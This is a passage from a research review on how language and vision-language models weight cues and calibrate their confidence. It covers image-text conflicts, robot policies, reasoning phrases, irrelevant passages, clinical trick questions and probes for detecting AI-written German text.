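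Between 39 and 78 percent of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range stated in the text, so a model with an average image weight of .3 may copy the text on most trials and read the image on the others. Switching between cues in this way loses the accuracy gained by combining them. In the example with the clear image, a judge that picks the image's value four times out of five and the text's value otherwise has an average image weight of .8, but its error is .063, larger than with the image alone.

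The results also depended on the set-up. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler from the image, five models almost ignored the image, giving it average weights of .00 to .07 when the ideal weights were .02 to .20. Leaving out the instruction to combine the two sources raised Phi-4-multimodal's slope from .11 to .29 and lowered Idefics3-8B's from .25 to .21.

An earlier study, *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025), blurred only the image and found that many of nine models then relied on it less. But models that were accurate with a single cue did not always weight the cues well. GPT-5 Mini estimated distances in a maze almost perfectly from a text description, yet it gave too much weight to the less accurate image when it had both.

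### Purple bananas and a failed check

The marker task doesn't test what models have learned about a cue's usual reliability, because the blur of the marker and the width of the range already show how imprecise each cue is. Xie and Alanwar's second experiment comes closer, because it uses a cue that gets its meaning from past experience, such as the word "banana" as a cue for yellow. They recoloured objects in photographs, for example turning a banana purple, and asked for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object" inside a box.

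The models named the colour shown in 64 to 79 percent of the unaltered photographs. Naming the object in the text lowered the probability of that answer by 4 to 9 percentage points. As Xie and Alanwar removed more colour from the photographs, this drop grew in five of the six models, relative to the answer's probability when the object was not named.

To find out how strong the pull should have been, they used Bayes' rule to combine each model's answer to "What color is a banana?" with its answer about the unnamed object. They checked this calculation on things with no typical colour, such as cars and cups, where the name should make no difference. The predicted probabilities were wrong by up to .32, so Xie and Alanwar dropped the comparison with an ideal. The experiment therefore shows that a learned association affects the answer, but not whether the association gets the right weight. (The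 failed check concerned the researchers' prediction, not the models' confidence.)

### Robots that ignore their instructions

Xie and Alanwar used simulated robot arms to vary what a cue predicted in training. A model called a policy controls each arm, using camera images and a written instruction. They used three sets of tasks. In the Goal set, one scene allows ten different tasks, so the policy needs the instruction to know which to do. In the Object set, every task has its own arrangement of objects, so the layout alone identifies the task. In the Spatial set, all tasks share one goal and differ only in where things start, so the instruction adds no information.

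They then kept the scene but replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible there, except in the Spatial set, where no such swap is possible. They also replaced the instruction with gibberish or left it blank.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: completes the swapped instruction | 97% | 97% |
| Object: completes the swapped instruction | 0–1% | 28% |
| Object: completes the scene's usual task instead | 97–100% | 30% |
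| Goal: succeeds with an unreadable instruction | 10–13% | 7–12% |
| Object: succeeds with an unreadable instruction | 97–100% | 62–72% |
| Spatial: succeeds with an unreadable instruction | 61–64% | 76–79% |

OpenVLA-OFT followed the instruction where it was the only cue to the task and ignored it where the layout was enough to identify the task. A single policy trained on all the sets did the same, so separate training doesn't explain the difference. π0.5 kept some reliance on the instruction in the Object set, and it completed neither task in 42 percent of the conflicts between instruction and layout.

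These weights depended on more than validity. The instruction named the right task in the training demonstrations of every set, so it was equally valid in all of them, but the sets differed in how much information it added beyond the layout. When two cues always agree in training, a policy can follow either one without making more errors, and nothing in the training data favors the one its users care about.

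The three sets differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that redundancy caused the neglect. Xie and Alanwar therefore trained the base OpenVLA model on the Goal demonstrations twice, once with a small coloured square in the corner of one camera image and once without. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, which made the square a perfect cue to the task.

The policy did not learn to use the square. When the square indicated one task and the instruction another, the policy completed the instructed task 92 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy completed the task indicated by the square 7 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 6 percent for the policy trained without squares in the same scenes.

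High validity in training was therefore not enough to give a cue weight. Xie and Alanwar argue that the base model could already use instructions, which fitted the demonstrations well and left few errors for the square to correct. With the coloured digits, shape matched the label only 75 percent of the time, so colour could correct many of the remaining errors. This explanation is plausible but untested. The square covered less than 2 percent of the image, and the training adjusted only a limited set of added parameters, so a larger square or fuller training might have produced a different result. To see whether a cue's weight rises with its validity, researchers would need to make the instruction wrong in some training episodes and vary how often the square was right.

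### Separating evidence from weight

A model may follow the text because the text is clearer or because the model gives text too much weight. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) separated these explanations using 2,765 conflicts between an image and a passage. In one, a photograph shows a skier on Fischer skis while the passage says they are Rossignol. Barua and colleagues blurred each image at up to five strengths and replaced up to 100% of the words in each passage, which gave 36 conditions per example.

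They measured each model's preference as the log odds of the text's answer against the image's answer, and fitted

s = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π_0

Here s is the model's preference when it has both sources, and the prior, π_0, is its preference when it has only the question. The evidence from the text, e_T, is the change in log odds when the model gets the passage alone, and e_V is the corresponding change for the image alone. Positive values favour the text's answer. For an ideal observer who treats the two sources as independent, both weights equal 1.

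Unlike the weights in the marker task, the β's here measure whether a model uses the evidence from each cue as strongly when the cues are combined as when that cue appears alone. Blurring an image weakens its evidence, moving e_V towards zero, so the model relies less on the image even if β_V stays the same.

The table gives the range of fitted weights across three image collections (scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes). R² is the share of variation in preferences that the equation explains.

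| Model | Text weight | Image weight | Text weight ÷ image weight | Mean R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | .83–.86 | .59–.78 | 1.06–1.45 | .85 |
| Gemma3-4B | .70–.77 | .61–.75 | .96–1.27 | .69 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | .43–.54 | .71–.82 | .56–.68 | .80 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | .46–.60 | .77–.93 | .56–.65 | .86 |

Qwen3.5-4B gave images more weight than text but still tended to follow the text on real-world scenes, because the text evidence there was much stronger. With undamaged inputs, the text evidence averaged 4.77 and the image evidence averaged 1.65 in the other direction. After multiplying by the weights, .48 for text and .71 for images, these become 2.27 and 1.17. The stronger text evidence is unsurprising, since the passages state their answer outright while a model has to interpret the image.

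Barua and colleagues fitted the weights to conditions in which at most one source was damaged, then tested them on new examples with both damaged. The R² values come from this harder test. Setting both weights to 1 reduced R² to between .48 and .72, and following only the more decisive source did even worse. The weights also carried over to new kinds of damage, with blacked-out pixels and vaguer passages. The weighted rule describes preferences between two answers, so it is compatible with the copying in the marker task, because the log odds can shift gradually even if every answer a model gives names just one source.

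The equation fits some models less well. Gemma3-4B's preferences were less predictable, and Qwen3.5-4B gave the prior only .53 to .66 of the weight the equation assumes. Some weights below 1 may reflect measurement noise. When Barua and colleagues fitted averages for each condition instead of single examples, many weights rose to about 1, but the text weights of Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash stayed between .55 and .74.

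The weights a model gives to images and text in one task may not apply to another. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) tested six models on conflicting arithmetic problems. Five of them shifted away from damaged text more strongly than from damaged images, but reliance on each source varied with the task.

Like the marker task, the study by Barua and colleagues shows a response to current noise. It can't show whether the weights came from each source's validity in training, because the researchers trained no models. It also doesn't measure calibration, because neither answer counted as correct.

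### Confidence when the sources conflict

Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, measured weights and calibration in the same four open models. They asked the models about photographs with known answers, then blurred or cropped the photographs or added false documents. The weights again come from log odds and would ideally be 1. Accuracy and ECE are for the conditions with altered photographs or false documents.

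| Model | Image weight | Text weight | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | .90 | .61 | 60% | .21 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | .75 | .70 | 55% | .16 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | .63 | .78 | 49% | .30 |
| LLaVA-0.5B | .59 | .78 | 41% | .20 |

All four models answered 93 to 94 percent of the questions correctly when the image was clear and the document was right. The two LLaVA models gave the cues almost the same weights but had quite different calibration errors, so the weights alone do not determine how well confidence matches accuracy. The table covers only four models, which is too few to tell whether better weights usually go with better calibration.

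A model can give the answer in the text without relying on the text. Basavaraj and Chandel tested this with pairs of questions. In one question, the image supported answer A and the document supported answer B, and in the other the two were swapped. In 28 to 41 percent of the pairs, the model gave the same answer both times, which suggests that it was biased toward that answer regardless of which source supported it.

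The false documents pose a problem similar to that of the selected city questions. If documents that accompany photographs are usually right, a model may have good reason to trust them, and an experiment that supplies only false ones will make its confidence look too high. Basavaraj and Chandel did not measure how reliable such documents were in training, so we cannot tell how much of the calibration error they report is tracking error and how much is shift effect.

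Confidence can go wrong even when the sources agree. When *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced photographs with detailed descriptions that kept most of their content, the LLaVA model it tested became less accurate and severely overconfident. Giving the model a new picture generated from the same description partly restored its calibration, although that picture could contain no more information about the original photograph than the description did.

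## Wording that changes a language model's confidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer then depends partly on that text. Phrases in the reasoning can act as cues. For example, a model might become more confident in its answer after writing "yes", even if its answers are no more accurate when that word appears.

In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) searched for such phrases by regressing confidence and correctness on the same cues, as a lens model analysis does. They tested seven models with public weights, five of which were reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The other two, Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) and Phi-4 mini (4 billion), reason step by step only when the prompt asks for it. The 21,500 multiple-choice questions came from five datasets: science and mathematics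 exams (MMLU), mathematical word problems (MathQA), reading comprehension (RACE) and everyday situations (HellaSwag and CosmosQA).

### Two regressions on the same words

The analysis had four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning for a question.
2. The researchers add the words "So, the answer is" and read off the probability of each option's letter. The probability of the model's chosen option, rescaled so that all options sum to 1, is its confidence.
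3. They count every sequence of one to five words in the reasoning and adjust the counts for the length of the text.
4. One regression predicts confidence from these counts, and another predicts whether the answer is right.

The regression for confidence finds the weights β that minimize

(1/2D)·Σ (y_i − f_i·β)² + λ·Σ |β_j|

where D is the number of reasoning texts, y_i is the confidence after text i, and f_i holds its counts. The second term penalizes large weights and sets the weights of unhelpful phrases to exactly zero. In the terms of the lens model, these weights estimate utilization, and the weights for correctness estimate validity.

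The table gives some results for R1 Qwen, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The sequences apparently leave out common words such as "the" and "to". The confidence weights are standardized, so they show which phrases matter most but not how many percentage points a phrase adds.

| Phrase | Occurrences | Weight for confidence | Weight for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| options answer | 972 | 2.35 | 0 |
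| looking | 27,776 | 2.16 | 0 |
| options hmm | 1,107 | 2.08 | 0 |
| answer wait let | 505 | 1.54 | 0 |
| perhaps | 91,550 | −3.89 | 0 |
| denote | 1,379 | −5.99 | 0 |
| equation let number | 109 | −7.35 | 0 |
| really stuck | 865 | −8.76 | 0 |

The phrase "options hmm" was linked to high confidence even though it sounds hesitant, while "really stuck" was linked to low confidence, as expected. Expressions people use when unsure, such as "um" or "I don't know", were not among the phrases most strongly linked to low confidence.

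The last column suggests that R1 Qwen's confidence follows phrases with no validity, but the evidence is weak because most of the accuracy regressions failed. Of the 35 regressions (one for each model and sequence length), 23 had an AUC of exactly .500, so they could not use any phrase to separate right answers from wrong ones. A phrase could have a weight of zero in such a regression even if it had some validity.

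R1 Qwen answered 77 percent of the MathQA questions correctly but only 52 percent of the HellaSwag questions, so a word like "denote", which marks a question as mathematical, should help predict accuracy. That relationship did not show up in these regressions. "Denote" may also have a large negative confidence weight simply because the model is less confident on mathematics, however the question is worded.

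The regressions that did work give better evidence. R1 Qwen's regression on three-word sequences had an AUC of .62 and still gave "answer wait let" a weight of zero. For GPT-oss, the regression on single words had an AUC of .77, and it contains the clearest case of a cue that moves confidence in the wrong direction. The word "maybe" appeared 47,610 times in the model's reasoning, with a weight of .52 for confidence and −1.84 for accuracy, so GPT-oss tended to be surer of its answer when its reasoning contained "maybe", although it was right less often.

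How the researchers measured confidence also matters. By the end of its reasoning, a model has often named its answer, and the added words mostly prompt it to repeat the letter. The resulting probability may reflect how strongly the text points to an option more than how likely that option is to be right. This would explain why "final answer" raised confidence in several models and why confidence hardly distinguished right from wrong answers (AUCs between .50 and .60 across the seven models). When the researchers instead asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 10, the phrases' weights were similar (correlations of .53 to .68 for sequences of up to four words).

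### Telling models to avoid the phrases

To test whether the phrases cause high confidence, Ozaki and colleagues took the five with the largest positive weights for each model and had that model answer the questions again. In one prompt, they told the model that certain words made it overconfident and that it should avoid them. In another, they told it that it was underconfident and should use those words, along with "confident and decisive language".

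Each cell gives the results with the original prompt, with the instruction to avoid the phrases, and with the instruction to use them, in that order. A model's mean confidence can be at most its accuracy plus its ECE. It equals that sum if the model was overconfident at every confidence level, as all seven appeared to be.

| Model | ECE | Accuracy | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | .334 / .318 / .312 | 63% / 63% / 62% | 96% / 95% / 93% |
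| R1 Qwen3 | .198 / .166 / .167 | 76% / 83% / 82% | 96% / 99% / 98% |
| Nemotron | .415 / .334 / .409 | 51% / 55% / 50% | 93% / 89% / 91% |
| Phi-4 | .199 / .194 / .209 | 80% / 73% / 71% | 99% / 93% / 92% |
| GPT-oss | .191 / .191 / .197 | 78% / 80% / 79% | 97% / 99% / 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 | .329 / .205 / .245 | 27% / 50% / 30% | 60% / 71% / 54% |
| Phi-4 mini | .285 / .128 / .132 | 66% / 65% / 25% | 95% / 78% / 38% |

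Avoiding the phrases lowered ECE in six models and left it unchanged in GPT-oss. If this happened because the phrases raise confidence, using them should have raised ECE. But using them raised ECE only in Phi-4 and GPT-oss and lowered it in the other five models. The last column suggests that using them also lowered confidence in Phi-4 and in four of those five, while R1 Qwen3's confidence rose along with its accuracy. Ozaki and colleagues nevertheless write that the instruction to use the phrases made models more overconfident, as expected.

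Qwen 2.5 improved mainly because it answered more questions correctly. With the original prompt, its accuracy was 27.4 percent, which is close to chance and very low for a model of its size. Avoiding the phrases raised this to 50.1 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from HellaSwag, where accuracy rose from 32 to 73 percent, and MathQA, where it rose from 21 to 47 percent. Accuracy on the other three datasets stayed at about 25 percent. The new instruction may have fixed a problem with how the model presented its answers. The model's mean confidence probably rose, even though the instruction was meant to lower it.

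For Phi-4 mini, two measures of the quality of its probabilities disagree. ECE fell from .285 to .128, but the Brier score, for which lower is better, worsened from .640 to .720. The values fit a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared differences for all options, not just the chosen one:

Σ_k (p_k − y_k)²

where p_k is the probability of option k and y_k is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 to 2, and a judge who gives each of four options 25 percent scores .75. A model that is right 65 percent of the time with an ECE of .128 would score about .55 if it spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options. Phi-4 mini's score was much worse than that, even though its AUC had risen from .51 to .71. ECE and AUC use only the probability of the chosen option. Either the model divided the remaining probability badly, or the measures do not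 describe quite the same answers.

A model can have a low ECE even when it no longer answers accurately. When DeepSeek-R1's Llama version was supposed to avoid its phrases, its ECE fell from .245 to .079, but its accuracy fell from 62 to 25 percent, and the researchers list this case among their failures. A model that guesses among four options and gives each about 25 percent is well calibrated.

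Further tests help separate the effect of the phrases from that of the rest of the instruction. When the prompt asked models to avoid the phrases but did not mention overconfidence, ECE fell by .011 instead of .081 in Nemotron and by .089 instead of .157 in Phi-4 mini. Much of the original effect therefore came from telling the models that they were overconfident. Asking them to avoid randomly chosen phrases raised ECE in all seven models, but it also cut accuracy by 2 to 47 points, so it was not a neutral comparison.

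The best evidence for a causal effect comes from a test that left the prompt unchanged and made the phrases less probable as the model wrote. This lowered ECE in several models and mostly preserved accuracy. Banning the phrases completely did not reliably improve ECE, and it greatly reduced accuracy in Qwen 2.5. The effect also seems to extend to questions that were not used to identify the phrases. When five models avoided phrases identified on three of the datasets, their ECE fell on the other two. However, AUC also fell in three of the models, including the two whose ECE improved most.

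Even the milder test changes everything the model writes after the point where a phrase would have appeared. A stricter test would insert or delete one phrase in a finished reasoning text and measure the model's probabilities again. Any change in confidence would then come from that phrase, because the rest of the text would be the same.

### An irrelevant passage

Wording in the question can also mislead a model. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote two versions of each of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, one with an added passage (median length 37 words) that looked relevant but did not change the answer. Thirty-eight models answered each version ten times, five with a request for an explanation and five without.

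The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59 to 46 percent. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models and rose by 0.2 points for the other. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be chance. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the stated reasoning in 86 percent of responses without the passage and 85 percent with it, so the explanations were little help in detecting the lower accuracy.

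Akimitsu also asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the versions with the passage .18 points easier on average (p = .071). The title's "more confident" overstates this result, because a difficulty rating is not a probability of being correct. A model can rate a problem as easy and still give its own answer a low probability of being correct, and these ratings correlated only −.19 with accuracy on the original problems. The result does suggest that the models did not detect that the passage made the problems harder for them.

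Agreement between a model's repeated answers is closer to a measure of confidence. It was scored on an index where 1 means that the model gave the same answer all five times. When the prompt asked for no explanation, the average score was .86 without the passage and .87 with it. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the scores were .88 and .87. Agreement therefore barely changed while accuracy dropped by 12 points. Models that reason by default became slightly less consistent with the passage, while those without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent in giving wrong answers.

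An irrelevant passage can mislead a model because textbook and exam problems seldom include facts that the solver doesn't need, so the presence of a fact in them is a fairly valid cue that it matters. Suppose the problem is to find how much a firm should produce to maximize its profit, and the text includes the fact that the firm's rent has doubled. Rent is a fixed cost, so the best output stays the same as long as the firm remains in business. But higher costs often do mean lower output, and a model that has learned to link the two would get the answer wrong, with nothing in the wording to lower its confidence.

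This example is invented because Akimitsu withheld the problems to keep them out of training data. The study did not measure how familiar the passages were, so other explanations remain possible. Any 37 extra words might make a long problem harder to follow. A model might also reasonably assume that whoever wrote the problem included the passage for a reason, and so answer a slightly different question. Adding passages of equal length that are unrelated to economics would help distinguish these explanations.

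The passage reduced accuracy more on problems that a model had rated as easy, by 17.6 points in the quarter rated easiest and 6.1 points in the quarter rated hardest. This is partly because a model cannot lose accuracy on a problem it never solves. Models had failed every attempt at the original version in 14 percent of the easiest-rated cases and 42 percent of the hardest-rated ones. When Akimitsu excluded such cases, the link between rated difficulty and accuracy loss weakened and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

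### Familiar signs in medical questions

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice medical questions built around cues that are usually valid. The questions are designed to provoke the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method keeps a person from seeing a better one. In one question, a patient takes a drug that prevents blood clots, which often suggests a brain bleed, but this patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. Another question involves measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, and OpenAI's o1 model proposed using a special forehead cuff that does not exist.

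The four best models in the study (DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1) answered 48 to 52 percent of the questions correctly, while five physicians averaged 66 percent. To measure confidence, Kim and colleagues asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and counted how often the answers agreed. By this measure, even the best models were overconfident, and smaller models more so. The models' Brier scores were also worse on these questions than on a set of ordinary clinical questions.

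Some of the questions also misled physicians. DeepSeek-R1 attempted each of the 20 questions that most physicians got wrong 15 times. It was right in at least 11 attempts on 9 of the questions, in at most 4 attempts on 8, and somewhere in between on the other 3. The model was usually consistent whether it was right or wrong, so agreement among its attempts is a poor guide to whether it is right on questions like these.

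Like the selected city pairs in Konstanz, the mARC-QA questions are cases in which a usually reliable cue fails. A doctor who suspects a brain bleed in patients on such drugs will often be right, and a model that does the same may have learned accurately how reliable the cue is. If so, its overconfidence on these questions is largely an effect of the shift. Akimitsu's design better measures the harm from a misleading cue because it compares two versions of the same problem, while Kim and colleagues had no versions of their questions without the misleading detail.

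### When stated confidence hardly varies

Wording can affect a model's stated confidence only if that confidence varies. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and told them to state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. On average, the models gave 91.7 percent of their answers a confidence of 95 percent or more, although they answered only 59 to 76 percent of the questions correctly. Two models never stated a confidence below 50 percent.

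If a model always states the same confidence, a regression of its confidence on any set of cues gives every cue a weight of zero. If it always states 95 percent, it is overconfident by 30 points on a set of questions where it gets 65 percent right, and perfectly calibrated on a set where it gets 95 percent right. Its apparent calibration on the easier set would come entirely from the choice of questions.

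The stated confidence of the models in Cacioli's study did vary somewhat. Their AUCs ranged from .53 to .68, and the one reasoning model stated lower confidence after longer reasoning, even when the analysis controlled for question difficulty. But for the median model, the probability of the answer's words explained only about 6 percent of the variation in stated confidence, so stated confidence reflected little of whatever that probability revealed about uncertainty.

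The prompt may be part of the problem. In a second test, the models had to choose one of ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and accuracy fell below 5 percent for five of the seven models. That prompt asked them to rate "the answer above" before they had given one. Cacioli tested only these two short prompts and cautions that the models may still represent their uncertainty internally.

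### Confidence and the decision to answer

A model's behaviour can reveal confidence that it does not state in words. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four larger models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the output probability of the chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline to answer.

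In all four models, confidence in the first round predicted which questions they would decline in the second. GPT-4o declined 57 percent of the questions, and an extra 10 points of confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline. Confidence predicted this choice much better than question difficulty did. But GPT-4o did not make full use of its confidence, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64 to 69 percent. Its confidence had an AUC of .90, so if it had answered only the 43 percent of questions where its confidence was highest, it would have been right on more than 80 percent of them.

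Kumaran and colleagues then changed the internal activity of Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters. They averaged its activity separately over 25 questions with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model answered new questions. Without this change, the model declined 28.2 percent of the questions. It declined 66.5 percent when they shifted its activity towards low confidence and 7.0 percent when they shifted it towards high confidence.

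This is causal evidence that the altered activity affects the decision, but the experiment may not isolate confidence. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the difference they added probably included a direct tendency to decline or answer as well as the model's certainty about the answer.

The four models also rated their answers in a separate step, using the same ten categories that had disrupted the smaller models. These ratings distinguished right from wrong answers less well than the output probabilities did, but adding them to an analysis that already included those probabilities improved the prediction of which questions a model would decline. The ratings thus appear to be linked to the decision to decline, although the researchers did not manipulate them separately.

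Researchers could combine the two kinds of experiment to test whether wording affects what a model does as well as its probabilities. They could insert a phrase such as "options hmm" into a fixed reasoning text and let the model decline to answer. If the phrase made the model answer more often without making it right more often, an invalid cue would have changed its behaviour.

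## Judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text

A model can misjudge a text because it never picked up the useful cues, or because it picked them up but used them badly. Its answers alone don't show which happened. To tell these apart, Laubrock split the judge's side of the lens model into two stages. In the first, encoding, the judging model turns the cues in a text into internal activity. In the second, readout, it turns that activity into an answer.

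The model had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The experimenter knows the right answer for every text, and the model has the whole text in its prompt, so it doesn't need to recall any facts. Simple word counts can also show whether a text contains useful cues.

### Models that don't recognize their own messages

In a pilot study, four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of short chat messages, using five versions of the prompt, and rated their confidence. Psychology students wrote some of the messages. Two of the four models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the others on the same topics, with instructions to write as if in a private group chat.

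With every version, each model called at most 16 percent of the AI messages AI-written. GPT-5.4 recognized no more than 7 percent of its own messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 no more than 14 percent. The confidence ratings contained more information than these answers suggest, at least in the larger models:

| Model | AUC of the confidence ratings |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .69–.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .63–.76 |
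| GPT-5.4 | .53–.73 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | .20–.34 |

This AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn AI message is rated closer to "AI" than a randomly drawn human message is. The AUC for discrimination in earlier sections compared right answers with wrong ones. Laubrock does not explain how the pilot combined answers and confidence into one scale, but the natural scale runs from "certainly human" through "unsure" to "certainly AI".

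On that scale, the two kinds of AUC are equal for a model that calls every message human. It is right about the human messages and wrong about the AI messages, and a message counts as more AI-like when the model is less sure that a person wrote it. If the four models also called most of the human messages human, GPT-5.4-mini was usually more confident when it was wrong than when it was right, while Claude Opus 4.6 was usually less confident when it was wrong. A user could then have found many of the AI messages by looking at Claude Opus 4.6's least confident answers.

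The pilot results do not include calibration, which would depend heavily on the proportion of AI and human messages. The chat collection in the main study has 239 AI messages and 61 human ones. A model that labeled every message human would be right 20 percent of the time, so 50 percent confidence would be 30 points too high. If the collection had equal numbers of both kinds, the same answers would be right half the time, and 50 percent confidence would match the model's accuracy.

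### Probes and sensitivity

The main study used models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. It compared six open base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, with the assistants their developers had post-trained from them. The models judged 103 passages from local newspaper articles, 238 summaries of textbook chapters, and the chat messages, which were cut to their first 25 words. Each collection paired human texts with AI texts on the same subjects.

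At every layer, a language model represents each position in the prompt as a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier, here a logistic regression, that uses these numbers as cues to predict whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Laubrock tested the probes on texts left out of training, and kept all texts based on the same human original in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe could not succeed by recognizing a topic.

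For the models' own answers, the score was the log odds of "KI" (AI) against "Mensch" (human) as the next word. The study measured probes and answers on the same scale, sensitivity or d′, which comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = √2·z(AUC)

Here z turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means chance performance, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of .76. A d′ of −1 corresponds to an AUC of .24, which means human texts usually get the more AI-like score.

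The table gives the median d′ of the probes and the mean d′ of the answers across the six models, all with the same plain prompt.

| Texts | Probes | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −.27 | −.47 |
| Newspaper passages | 2.66 | .11 | −.29 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | .42 | .01 |

The probes separated human from AI texts well in every model and collection, but the models' own answers were often close to chance or below it. The post-trained Qwen3 8B had the lowest score, a d′ of −1.30 (an AUC of about .18), on newspaper passages in its usual chat format.

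The cues were ordinary, since a classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats and an AUC of at least .99 on the other two collections. The probes therefore show that the models encoded these cues, but not that the models had formed a deeper idea of authorship or that their answers used what the probes found. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which covers questions about cause and effect, applies a stricter test. It counts an answer as encoded only if the probe's output also reverses when the causal direction in a matching question is reversed, and if random directions in the model's activity do no better than chance.

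### A wrong threshold or a wrong order

In 23 of the 36 conditions with the plain prompt, a model gave the same answer to more than 95 percent of the texts. A misplaced threshold can cause this even when the model's underlying scores separate the two classes well. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion parameters that judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "YES" every time, but its log odds separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of .89, not far below the .96 of an internal probe. Moving the threshold by an amount fitted on other problems raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent.

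Claude Opus 4.6 may have had a misplaced threshold in the pilot, since it called nearly all the AI messages human but its ratings were still informative. A misplaced threshold cannot explain a negative d′, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the texts' scores. If human texts get more AI-like scores than AI texts, the readout must be giving some cues the wrong sign.

Villuri and colleagues also found such a reversal. When they replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, a 4-billion-parameter model's scores had an AUC of .03 in one arrangement. Changing the threshold could not have corrected its answers, but reversing the scores would have. For authorship, the right correction depends on the type of text. The post-trained Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −.81 on the chats and .68 on the textbook summaries, so reversing its scores would improve its judgments of the chats but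 worsen those of the summaries.

### What post-training changed

Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by .34 on average (95 percent interval .11 to .56). For a model at chance, a drop of this size would lower AUC from .50 to .41. d′ fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version, and it fell on average in all six model families, though only slightly in two. Across three wordings of the prompt, the mean drop was .29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with all three. Post-training therefore tended to lower d′ across models and prompts, but it may not do so for a particular model.

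Laubrock applied the lens model equation to the chats to find out which of 34 text properties the answers followed. For four of the models after post-training, the matching index G was between −.49 and −.61, so their answers largely weighted these cues in the wrong direction. Most of these models treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI. But in this collection, human messages had more long words and adjectives, while AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary.

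One possible reason is that the models learned what AI writing used to be like. Earlier assistants wrote formally, and many texts about AI describe them that way, but newer models can imitate a casual chat. A cue that was once valid would then point to the wrong answer. The study could not test this directly, and two models do not fit the pattern neatly. The Qwen3 base model already weighted the cues the wrong way (G = −.53), and OLMo 2 weighted them mostly the right way after the first stage of post-training (G = .37).

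That first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. It accounted for nearly all of the decline on the textbook summaries in OLMo 2 and Apertus, two models whose developers had released intermediate versions. To see whether encoding or readout had changed, Laubrock copied internal states from the fine-tuned version of each model into the base version while both processed the same prompt.

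At layer 16 of 32, copying the fine-tuned model's states at the words of the text into the Apertus base model left d′ unchanged at .43. Copying the states at the positions after the text, which hold the question and the answer cue, lowered d′ to −.42. This is below the fine-tuned model's own −.04, so such hybrids can behave in ways that neither version does. In the lower layers, the states of the text also carried part of the change in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the readout changed, but the encoding also changed somewhat.

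Post-training also changed how the models used a stated base rate. Raising the stated share of AI-written texts from 20 to 80 percent raises the prior odds that a text is AI-written from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge would multiply its odds for every text by 16. The Gemma 3 4B base model multiplied them by only about 1.2, while its post-trained version multiplied them by about 42,000, or by about 270 when the base-rate sentence gave the human share first. All six base models reacted too little, and five of the six post-trained models reacted too much, partly because post-trained models gave more extreme odds in general. Telling such a model about a label shift to correct its confidence could make that confidence much worse.

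### Training on correctly labelled news

Would a model judge authorship well if its training contained correct examples? Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in four of five conditions added about 2,000 judgments of German news texts. The human articles came from an Austrian newspaper, and two open models wrote the AI articles. The conditions were:

- correct authorship labels
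- labels that followed a stereotype, with the more formal half of the human texts and of the AI texts labelled "AI"
- random labels
- the same texts with a different question, whether the text was about politics, business or society
- no added judgments

The table shows the d′ of the answers, averaged over three training runs.

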